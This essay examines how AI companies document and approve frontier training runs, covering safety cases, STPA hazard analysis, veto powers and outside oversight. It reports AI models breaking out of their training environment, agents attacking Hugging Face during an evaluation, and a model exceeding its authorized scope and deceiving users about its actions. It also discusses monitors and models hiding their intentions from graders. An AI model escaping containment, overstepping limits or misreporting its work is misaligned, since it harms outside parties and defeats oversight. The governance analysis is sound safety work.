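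Suppose the main claim is that the model will do no harm outside its training environment. The author might support this with two smaller claims, that the model has no way out and that, if it found one, staff would notice and stop it before it did damage. Attempts to break out would provide evidence for the first claim, and timed drills for the second. Laying out the argument this way shows where it is weak. For example, if a model could do serious damage in five minutes and staff need twenty to respond, the main claim depends on the first claim alone.

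Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must be about outcomes, so an author who lists the good practices the developer followed must also explain why those practices make the system safe.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that confirmation bias affects people who set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. A careful format doesn't remove this bias and may make a one-sided argument look more convincing.

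A British accident supports her point. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, written mainly by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, but it did not properly address the danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after some 30 years of flying.

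No frontier model has a 30-year record, so an AI team cannot make quite the same mistake. But by the time someone writes a safety case for an RL run, the company may have reserved the chips and planned a product around the result, in which case the author knows which conclusion their colleagues want.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the burden of proof lies on the developer. As Buhl and colleagues describe the method, reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. This helps only if the reviewers are independent and have enough time. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the documents but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for risks.

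Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence either way on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. That opinion deserves only modest weight because practitioners are judging a method they use themselves. In the Nimrod case, nobody with enough knowledge and independence made the safety case's authors defend their assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "defensible" arguments, but an author has to defend an argument only if somebody challenges it.

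Another remedy is to start the analysis from harm instead of safety. A flight test team does this when it fills in a test hazard analysis, and Leveson helped develop a more elaborate method that starts the same way.

### From losses to causes

That method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works as designed, whereas many older methods focus on parts that might break. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a scenario in which an AI agent helps a company's researchers with confidential code and nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy.

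An analyst using STPA starts by listing losses, outcomes that the people concerned consider unacceptable. Mylius listed six and concentrated on the theft of intellectual property. The analyst then lists hazards, conditions that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances. Mylius's example had 18, beginning with the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Negating a hazard gives a rule the system must follow, in this case that the agent must not send such data out.

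The next step is to draw the control structure, a map of who or what gives commands and what information they get back. The analysis covers the company as well as the AI. Mylius's map included the agent, the employee using it, the monitors, a human auditor who checks suspicious work, and the team responsible for the safeguards.

The analyst then considers how each command on the map could be unsafe. Nobody may give the command when it is needed, or it may cause harm when given, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, last too long, or end too soon. In the example, if the safeguards team is late in giving the order to shut down the agent, data may already have left the company.

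Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur. Mylius described a team that detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the agent is doing urgent research for the company and the team believes closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff disagree but lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the company loses its code even though nothing has broken.

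The scenario came from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and others, 2025), whose lead author was one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed. Mylius identified several causes of failure that a fuller version of that safety case would need to address. They included the delayed shutdown, a command to clear the agent's memory that fails, with nobody checking that it worked, and a human auditor whose mistaken approval nobody reviews. Some of these causes are technical, but an analysis limited to software would omit the ones that concern people and management.

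The study is limited evidence for the method. Korbak and his coauthors had not meant their sketch to be complete, so adding to it was not a hard test. Mylius examined only four unsafe commands in depth, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might have led to the same causes. He also did not compare STPA with a group of experts discussing the same scenario without it. He analyzed internal deployment rather than training, although much of the map would also apply to an RL run.

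STPA also applies to the July attack. OpenAI gave no order to stop its agents during the attack because it didn't know they were responsible. In STPA terms, missing information kept anyone from giving a necessary command. An analyst who had considered the command "stop the evaluation" beforehand would have had to ask how anyone would know when to give it.

Mylius cites a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers, working part-time, took five months to find defects behind at least four major incidents that the analysis would probably have prevented. Five months is far too long to spend on each RL run, but a company could draw most of the control diagram once and update it when a run adds a tool or changes who can stop the work. Dividing the analysis into small steps also makes AI models easier to use for this work, since a person can check each step. Mylius notes that other researchers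 still regard AI-written safety arguments as experimental.

A company could use STPA to find what might go wrong and a safety case to argue that its precautions are sufficient. A reviewer could then easily spot any cause identified through STPA that the safety case did not address.

### What OpenAI wants written down

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its first guidelines for documenting RL runs. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. This extended its documentation to the training stage, since the risk assessments in its May 2026 governance framework had covered released models and, for some risks, models in internal use.

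The technical part of the documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, the team must show how it kept the run from rewarding bad behavior. It should use AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty tasks, and adjust the graders to penalize cheating, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that learns to please them might start hiding what it intends. The team should also track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, since it may then behave well only during the test, and set levels of such awareness that would block the run.

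To check containment, the team has to test both the isolated environment and the research systems around it. OpenAI recommends attacking these defenses with checkpoints from frontier runs, after analyzing the safety of the attack exercise. The tests should include every service the model could access, such as a stored copy of web pages. The team should keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

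The monitoring system should catch nearly all known types of bad behavior, even if it also raises false alarms. Staff must answer priority alerts within a set time, or the run pauses.

In the operational part, a second author writes a dissent report after the team finishes its safety case, as 卜 explained in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case's claims are true. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on the case if someone discovers a problem that may invalidate it, such as a new security flaw.

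The dissent report is OpenAI's most direct answer to Leveson's objection, because it assigns one person to argue against the conclusion. Its value depends on whether that person is a colleague from the same team, who would understand the run well but be under the same deadline, or someone from a separate safety team, who would be freer to object but might miss details. An assigned dissenter may also write only a token objection, particularly by the tenth run, whereas dissenters on an Edwards board write down their objections because they disagree.

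The guidelines apply to RL training and do not cover internal or external deployment, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. By November, it was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its researchers could be filing documents called safety cases well before those documents meet the standard the company described in September.

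Much of what OpenAI asks for is also a list of good practices. Buhl and colleagues would require a team to explain why the run is safe enough, and a team could follow every item on the list without doing that. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but worried about relying on lists of risks, and doubted that following the guidelines in full would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. The Edwards rule on unexpected test events is similarly broad.

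OpenAI's experience supports the worry about lists. In July 2026, it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. An author who listed hazards from those evaluation results would have missed those failures.

### A hazard sheet for one run

The sheet below is an invented example that applies the Edwards form to an RL run in which a model learns to fix software. The model can write and execute code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. A full analysis would have a separate sheet for each hazard.

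| Box | Illustrative entry | Evidence or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Code run by the model reaches a computer outside the isolated environment. | Evidence: a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet in September 2026. |
| Causes | A network setting leaves a route open. A shared service has a security flaw. A faulty task rewards the model for leaving. | Evidence for known causes. Judgment on whether the list is complete. |
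| Effects | The model breaks into another organization, steals data, or disables a service on which lives depend. | Evidence for a break-in, from July 2026. Judgment for anything worse. |
| Precautions | The network lead shall close all routes to the internet, and test them before the run and after every change. A second engineer shall check a sample of the tasks and graders before the run. The run lead shall not start the run unless the monitor is working. | Evidence from tests. Judgment on whether they will hold against a stronger model. |
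| Emergency actions | The on-call engineer shall stop the model's output and disconnect the environment. The security lead shall preserve the records and warn any organization affected. | Evidence from timed drills. Judgment on how much harm the model could do first. |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Mostly judgment |
| Probability | Remote, with all precautions in place | Judgment |

The last two entries use the scales in MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, which has four levels of severity. As at Edwards, a mishap is catastrophic if it causes a death or a permanent total disability. It is also catastrophic if it causes irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical mishaps include those that cause a permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps include those that cause a loss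 of at least $100,000 or an injury that makes someone miss a day of work. Anything less severe is negligible.

The probability levels are frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable, with a separate level for hazards that designers have eliminated. In the standard's example ranges, frequent means a chance of at least 10 percent over the life of an item, probable means 1 to 10 percent, occasional means 0.1 to 1 percent, remote means one in a million to 0.1 percent, and improbable means less than one in a million.

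The boxes for emergency actions can include measured response times. In the September escape, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reported. A team could practice the whole sequence and record how long it takes. OpenAI's replay of the July attack suggests that the sequence can be fast enough to prevent a breach, since the first alert came long before the breach occurred. But the company already understood the incident when it ran the replay, and a more capable model might move much faster.

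Engineers can also test the precautions before the run by having today's strongest model attack the isolated environment. These tests have a weakness particular to training, because a failed attack is good evidence about that model but weaker evidence about the one that will exist when the run ends.

To rate severity, the team has to decide on the worst credible outcome. The July attack offers some guidance, but nobody knows whether a similar break-in could disable a hospital. The military scale also measures only injuries, environmental damage and financial loss. It has no entry for a model that copies itself to somebody else's computers, so the team would have to guess what harm this might eventually cause.

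The analysis must also specify what each probability covers. MIL-STD-882E uses the life of an item, such as an aircraft, but an RL run has no obvious equivalent. If the chance of an escape is one in a million each time the model attempts a task, and the run includes 100,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one escape is about 9.5 percent, near the top of the "probable" band. The sheet should therefore give the probability for the whole run, though even that figure would be an informed guess.

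The word descriptions used at Edwards might lead to a harsher rating, because under them mishaps in similar testing count against a new test. Reviewers who considered the July evaluation similar to this run would reject "remote" unless the team could show that its new precautions made the comparison invalid.

The choice of probability rating can change who has to approve the run. On the MIL-STD-882E grid, a catastrophic hazard is a serious risk if its probability is remote and a high risk if its probability is occasional. At Edwards, the same increase sends the decision to a more senior officer. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to write "remote", and little evidence could prove that rating wrong. An AI company could reduce the temptation by having the run team fill in everything down to the emergency actions and leave severity and probability for the reviewers to rate.

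## Who inside an AI company can refuse a training run or a release

After reviewers rate the hazards of an RL run, someone has to decide whether it starts. At Edwards, the risk rating determines who decides, because a higher risk needs the signature of a more senior commander. AI companies' rules usually mention a committee, a chief executive and a board, but it takes some reading to work out which of them can stop a run.

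### Advice, veto and acceptance

An adviser examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the work can go ahead against that advice. Someone with a veto can stop the work by withholding consent, even if everyone else wants to proceed. Someone who accepts the risk gives the order to proceed, knowing what could still go wrong, and is accountable for the outcome.

One person may hold more than one of these powers. The approval authority at Edwards, for example, accepts the risk and can also refuse it by not signing. Separating the powers carelessly causes problems. A head of safety who can only advise may be blamed for an accident they warned about, and an executive with a veto can let a bad run proceed without having to answer for the outcome.

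Some advisers also have more power than others. The Edwards board, for example, can delay a test by withholding its signature, and a commander who disagrees still has to wait for the board to finish.

### Who holds each power at three companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of leaders from across the company. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group assesses a model's dangerous abilities and the residual risk, then recommends whether to deploy the model. The chief executive, or someone they designate, accepts the residual risk and makes the go/no-go decision. OpenAI states in the framework that its leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group has less leverage than the Edwards board because it cannot delay a decision or change who makes it.

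The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025) reports that a company spokesperson said the terms were meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Short terms also let the leadership replace a member who objects too often without dismissing anyone.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI (2024) first formed the committee, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee later that year. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional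 company, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model.

These 2025 rules were still the most detailed in late 2026, although OpenAI was rewriting them. The company's May 2026 governance framework refers readers to them for deployment decisions. In November, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording lets someone else choose which determinations the group sees.

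Anthropic's rules gave more power to a single official. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions that depended on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. The officer and the chief executive made the final determination together. If both had to agree, each had a veto in practice. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

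Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* gave the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council as examples. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) When tests showed a model nearing a dangerous level of ability, a council had to approve the response plan. If a model had reached that level, a council also had to find its safety case adequate before general release.

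| Body | Power | Who appoints it | Training or deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises | OpenAI's leadership | Deployment, including some internal use, and selected checkpoints |
| OpenAI: chief executive or designee | Accepts the risk and can refuse | The board appoints the chief executive, who may name a designee | Both |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions, which the board can reverse | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Both, through oversight of the leadership |
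| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Approves jointly with the chief executive | Not specified in the policy | Both |
| Anthropic: chief executive (2025 policy) | Accepts the risk jointly with the officer | The board | Both |
| Anthropic: board (2025 policy) | Approves changes to the policy | The trust and the shareholders | Neither directly |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust (2025 policy) | Advises on the policy | Existing trustees | Neither directly |
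| Google DeepMind: internal councils (2025 framework) | Approve response plans and safety cases | Not specified in the framework | Mainly deployment |

OpenAI's advisory group reviews training only in certain cases. The company may select a checkpoint for review if it expects the model to pose a severe risk before release. An ordinary RL run on a less capable model could start without the group seeing anything about it.

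Outsiders also cannot easily tell who is responsible for a decision. In the May 2026 framework, OpenAI assigns legal compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. Neither this framework nor the 2025 one requires OpenAI to publish the name of the person who accepted the risk, whereas at Edwards that name is on the approval page.

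### OpenAI's proposal for several vetoes

In its September 2026 guidelines for RL runs, OpenAI proposed that several senior leaders review a run's safety case and that each be able to veto the run, IT之家 reported. The reviewers would be a head of research or research vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. OpenAI said it had begun putting the guidelines into practice and expected to keep adjusting them.

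Under the 2025 rules, an advisory group that finds the safeguards inadequate sends a recommendation to the chief executive, who can reject it. Under the September proposal, an objection from the head of safety would be enough to stop the run. The people who want to start it would then have to improve the safeguards or persuade the head of safety.

Giving more reviewers a veto can catch more fatal flaws, but it can also block more sound runs. Suppose, for illustration, that three reviewers judge independently and any one of them can refuse a run. If each has a 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a safety case, the chance that at least one spots it is 87.5 percent. If each wrongly rejects one sound run in ten, together they reject about 27 percent of sound runs.

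The three reviewers at OpenAI would not be independent in that sense. They would read the same document, rely on the same tests and ultimately answer to the same chief executive. If a containment test was faulty, all three might believe its result. Each might also read less carefully because the other two were checking too. A second or third veto would be more useful if the company gave each holder different evidence, for example by having the head of safety commission a separate attack on the isolated environment.

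The research leader on the list also has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's guidelines make the senior managers in charge of a run, such as a head of research or a research vice president, responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident. Their performance reviews should cover both. The person in charge of a run could therefore be one of the people who approve it. Edwards would exclude anyone with so direct a stake from its safety board. This does little harm as long as the other two people on the list can still refuse, but a run approved by its own manager has at most two independent checks.

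OpenAI uses performance reviews to make training teams push for safety and alignment work themselves. A research leader who could lose a promotion over a careless safety case has at least some personal reason to get it right. But people who expect to be penalized for every incident may report fewer. The company could reduce the temptation to hide incidents by judging managers on how thorough the safety case was and how quickly they reported problems, and by penalizing concealed incidents far more severely than reported ones.

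The 2025 framework gives the chief executive every final decision, so unless the rewritten version changes this, Altman could presumably overrule a veto or move its holder to another job. The dismissal of three safety researchers in October, whatever the reason for it, will have reminded staff that the leadership controls their jobs. A veto would be more secure if only the board's committee could override it, in writing, and if the company also needed the committee's consent to remove a veto holder.

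Mowshowitz wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that vetoes weren't all held at one level of management. Technical staff may know about a fault that the safety case omits. But giving every researcher a veto would let one person block the whole company, and a narrower right might be enough. A company could let any member of the run team force a second review before the run starts, while leaving the decision to the senior reviewers.

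### The August pause and the held run

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each affected job and decided which could safely resume. Later that year, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

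OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists two triggers: the July attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had stated earlier in August that Astra took no part in the attack, so these were separate problems. According to Mowshowitz, Altman gave the journalist Alex Heath a further reason, which was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

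The pause delayed research, and OpenAI estimated that the new monitors that came with it needed extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models used to produce their output. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

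OpenAI resumed RL training after strengthening its research environments, attacking them to look for weaknesses and extending its monitoring. For the largest run, the company also wanted results from smaller runs and more evidence of alignment. It did not say when that run would go ahead, and its August announcement set no pass mark for the smaller runs. Without one, outsiders could not tell whether a decision to proceed was based on good evidence or impatience.

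The company also didn't say who ordered or ended the pause. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research, spoke to reporters about the changes, according to eWeek. Under the 2025 framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his designee.

That framework had a stricter rule than the one OpenAI appeared to follow. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI told Axios on August 7 that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Eleven days later, some Astra training and evaluations were running under new security requirements, while many other jobs remained paused.

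OpenAI can defend this. In early August it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, but it did not formally classify Astra as Critical until it published *Path to Astra* on September 1. It had also begun defining the stricter requirements, the step the framework says should end a halt. But the same leadership accepts the risk and approves the standard that allows work to continue. This kind of rule requires the company to stop and write down its requirements, but it gives no one else the power to judge whether they are strict enough.

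### The September pause

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a model in training got around its internet restrictions. This broader pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. The company said at the time that it would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, the Associated Press reported.

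Work resumed in October. The public does not know who judged that the condition had been met, or on what evidence. By November, OpenAI was describing training without live internet access as the responsible approach, which suggests at least one of the additional safeguards was stricter isolation.

According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, and gave this as a reason for common standards, so that cautious developers would not lose ground to rivals. It gave no figure. Eleven days is short compared with the months it takes to develop a frontier model, but thousands of idle chips are expensive, and staff may have needed longer to restart every job.

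The September incident also counts against whatever review ended the August pause. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments, yet a model in training found a way out about a month after the company described the changes. Either the reviewers missed an existing way out, or someone created one later without a new review. In a flight test program, a second unexpected event so soon after clearance to resume would raise questions about the clearance.

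### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken.

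Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Persistence makes an agent useful but may also lead it to ignore a limit, so a safety reviewer and a product manager could disagree about whether the same test result was good news.

Jain's public role suggests that the safety organization had real influence, and the concerns came from researchers who had tested the model internally. It's less clear whether anyone used a veto. According to Mowshowitz, Altman described the decision as a normal business one because the model would not have been good for users. If so, safety and commercial interests favored the same decision, and the case offers little evidence of what happens when they conflict.

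The loss to OpenAI was probably modest. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company still had a new model to sell. It also hoped to give the same base model more RL training and use it for later versions. OpenAI abandoned that version rather than pausing it, and any successor would need its own approval.

### Anthropic's decision to wait

Anthropic's decision, announced on November 30, is the only one of these that an executive explained at length in his own name. Dario Amodei said the company would delay its next pretraining run by six weeks or more to improve alignment as well as security. Business Standard reported that he stressed that neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the decision.

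Amodei argued that six weeks matters in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. The decision came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised a record $81 billion, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. New shareholders might have preferred a faster schedule, but a company that has just raised that much money can afford to wait.

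Amodei's own judgment of the progress determines whether training starts in January, and outsiders have no stated target to check it against. He made a similar judgment in February 2025, when safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. He was about to close a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own models, but he told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

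Amodei called that delay "painful". The advisers did not need a veto because the person who could accept the risk listened to them, but a veto matters when that person does not listen.

### How companies loosen their own commitments

A company can also change the rule that would have required it to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

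Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Amodei made a related argument in November, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

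The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger if a rival reaches the same ability a month later with weaker safeguards. But it applies to some hazards much better than others. A rival's conduct does not affect whether Anthropic's own model will break out of its training environment, and an escape would harm people whether or not another company was also taking risks. The new condition is also weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company most needs a rule to restrain it.

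OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a narrower exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI explains that a rival's release could raise the overall risk so much that OpenAI's precautions would achieve less than before.

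The last two conditions make the exception harder to abuse because outsiders would learn of the change and could compare the two companies. OpenAI would still judge the overall risk itself. If a second company then used OpenAI's lower standard to justify lowering its own, both could comply with such a rule while protection fell across the industry.

Flight testers also take account of what others have done. A test at Edwards may get a lower risk rating if other crews have flown similar tests without trouble, because their experience is evidence that the test is safe. A rival's release of a poorly protected model shows only that some of the danger will exist anyway, not that another release would be safe.

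Competition can also encourage restraint. In September, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic could hold back its next large models because it was ahead and OpenAI had slowed down. Two months later Anthropic delayed a run, although Amodei gave security and alignment as his reasons. The weaker pledge did not stop the company from choosing caution, but its leaders can reverse such a choice whenever they like. Under the old pledge, they would at least have had to explain why they were breaking it.

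Requiring board approval for changes may not prevent this kind of loosening. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the board to approve any change, so if the company followed its rule, the directors agreed to weaken the pledge. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the leadership then decides. The leaders can therefore amend a framework that is supposed to restrain them, though the board can reverse their decisions.

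### Whether riskier decisions should go higher

The Air Force has good reasons for sending riskier tests to senior officers. They can weigh one program against others, find money for a safer method, or cancel the test. They also have more to lose if a test goes badly, and a junior officer shouldn't have to be responsible for a possible disaster.

Only someone near the top of OpenAI could have stopped RL training across the company for two weeks or delayed a new pretraining run by six weeks. A middle manager would have had to persuade several departments that each stood to lose something.

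The most senior people also feel the commercial pressure most directly, because they negotiate with investors, promise products to customers and watch what rivals release. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) gives an example of what this pressure can lead to. Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

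The journalists saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously and their account may leave out other reasons the executives had. It is still the best available evidence of what happens when a warning reaches executives. The employees could only advise the executives, who received the warning before the attack and effectively accepted the risk by continuing.

Frenkel and colleagues also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. A chief executive who formally accepts the risk may therefore know little about it. Edwards reduces this problem by requiring a written package and a signature for each test, so the officer is at least shown what they are accepting.

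The public record of pauses probably makes senior executives look more cautious than they are. Companies announce their pauses, often with an essay from the chief executive. They have little reason to announce that work continued over an objection, and outsiders learn of such cases mainly through leaks. Four well-publicized decisions to wait therefore cannot show how often the same executives went ahead despite warnings.

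David Robinson, the former lead author of OpenAI's safety reports, blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Requiring more signatures would not fix that culture by itself, because executives in a hurry can sign a form quickly, and a head of safety who feels the same urgency may never use a veto.

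Even so, a company can involve both senior and junior decision-makers by separating the authority to approve from the authority to refuse. More dangerous work could require approval from someone more senior, as it does at Edwards, so that only the chief executive could approve the largest RL runs. Several people lower down could keep the authority to refuse, including at least one whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release schedule. For the most dangerous steps, the board's safety committee could also have to consent before work starts, instead of having the power to reverse the chief executive's decision afterward, since a reversal is of little use when an RL run can do its damage in a day.

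OpenAI's advisory group could have the same protection as the Edwards board if its risk rating determined who had to approve a run and the leadership could not change the rating. This would make it harder to start a dangerous run than to stop one, but it would also delay some worthwhile runs. It would depend on reviewers rating the risk honestly, since a run they rated as routine would never reach the chief executive or the committee.

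## Whether the power to refuse should sit outside the company

Everyone who can refuse a run under these arrangements works for the company or sits on its board. The people a bad run might hurt often have no connection with the company, and nobody asks them beforehand.

Flight testing differs on both counts. The officer who approves a test at Edwards holds public office and answers, through the chain of command, to an elected government. Most of the danger falls on a crew who have studied the hazards and can call off the test themselves. Separate federal rules protect everyone else. A US manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it flies a prototype, and it has to test over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic. The company makes most other decisions about how to test.

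AI training has no equivalent rule. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's July evaluation and did not know it was exposed. An executive who accepts the risk of such a test accepts it partly on behalf of other companies, their customers, and perhaps patients in a hospital whose computers fail. OpenAI accepts part of the principle behind such a rule. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic processes should decide how fast AI advances, rather than any single lab.

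This argument supports outside authority over some decisions but not all. A run that could only waste money or damage the developer's own files is the developer's business. Even a risk to strangers doesn't always call for permission in advance. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect turns up. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, wrongly lists cars among the products that the United States vets before they reach the public. Self-certification is tolerable for cars because a faulty one usually hurts a few people at a time and its owner can bring it back. Outside permission is easier to justify when the first failure could be very large, or when nobody can undo the step, such as publishing a model's weights.

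The argument also does not show that an outsider would judge better. A regulator that had a public mandate but lacked competent staff would give the public a say without protecting it much.

### From audits to licenses

An audit is the weakest outside check, because the auditor can describe what a company does but has no say in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, since a model can do harm without being released.

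The paper grades audits on four levels. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more access and covers more of the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and as of 2026 the top two levels are not feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they also know better than most people what companies withhold.

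Embedded evaluators see more because they stay inside the company. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, before Altman did the same for OpenAI. In November, Amodei proposed requiring them by law, with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). For now, they depend on company promises and contracts like the ones OpenAI signed in November. Even with that access, they may have no more power than employees do. Before the July attack, two OpenAI employees with plenty of access warned executives about poor monitoring, but the tests continued.

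An industry standards body would write common rules that outside assessors could apply. The companies that signed September's White House accord promised to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The body's power to refuse would depend on what happened to a member that ignored it. FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers, can fine and expel its members, and expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers to belong. An AI body without that legal support could only ask its members to comply.

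Governments can also test models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, does this for companies that volunteer. OpenAI wants Congress to make the tests compulsory for the most capable models. Under its proposal, CAISI could recommend precautions but could not "approve or block deployments", and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

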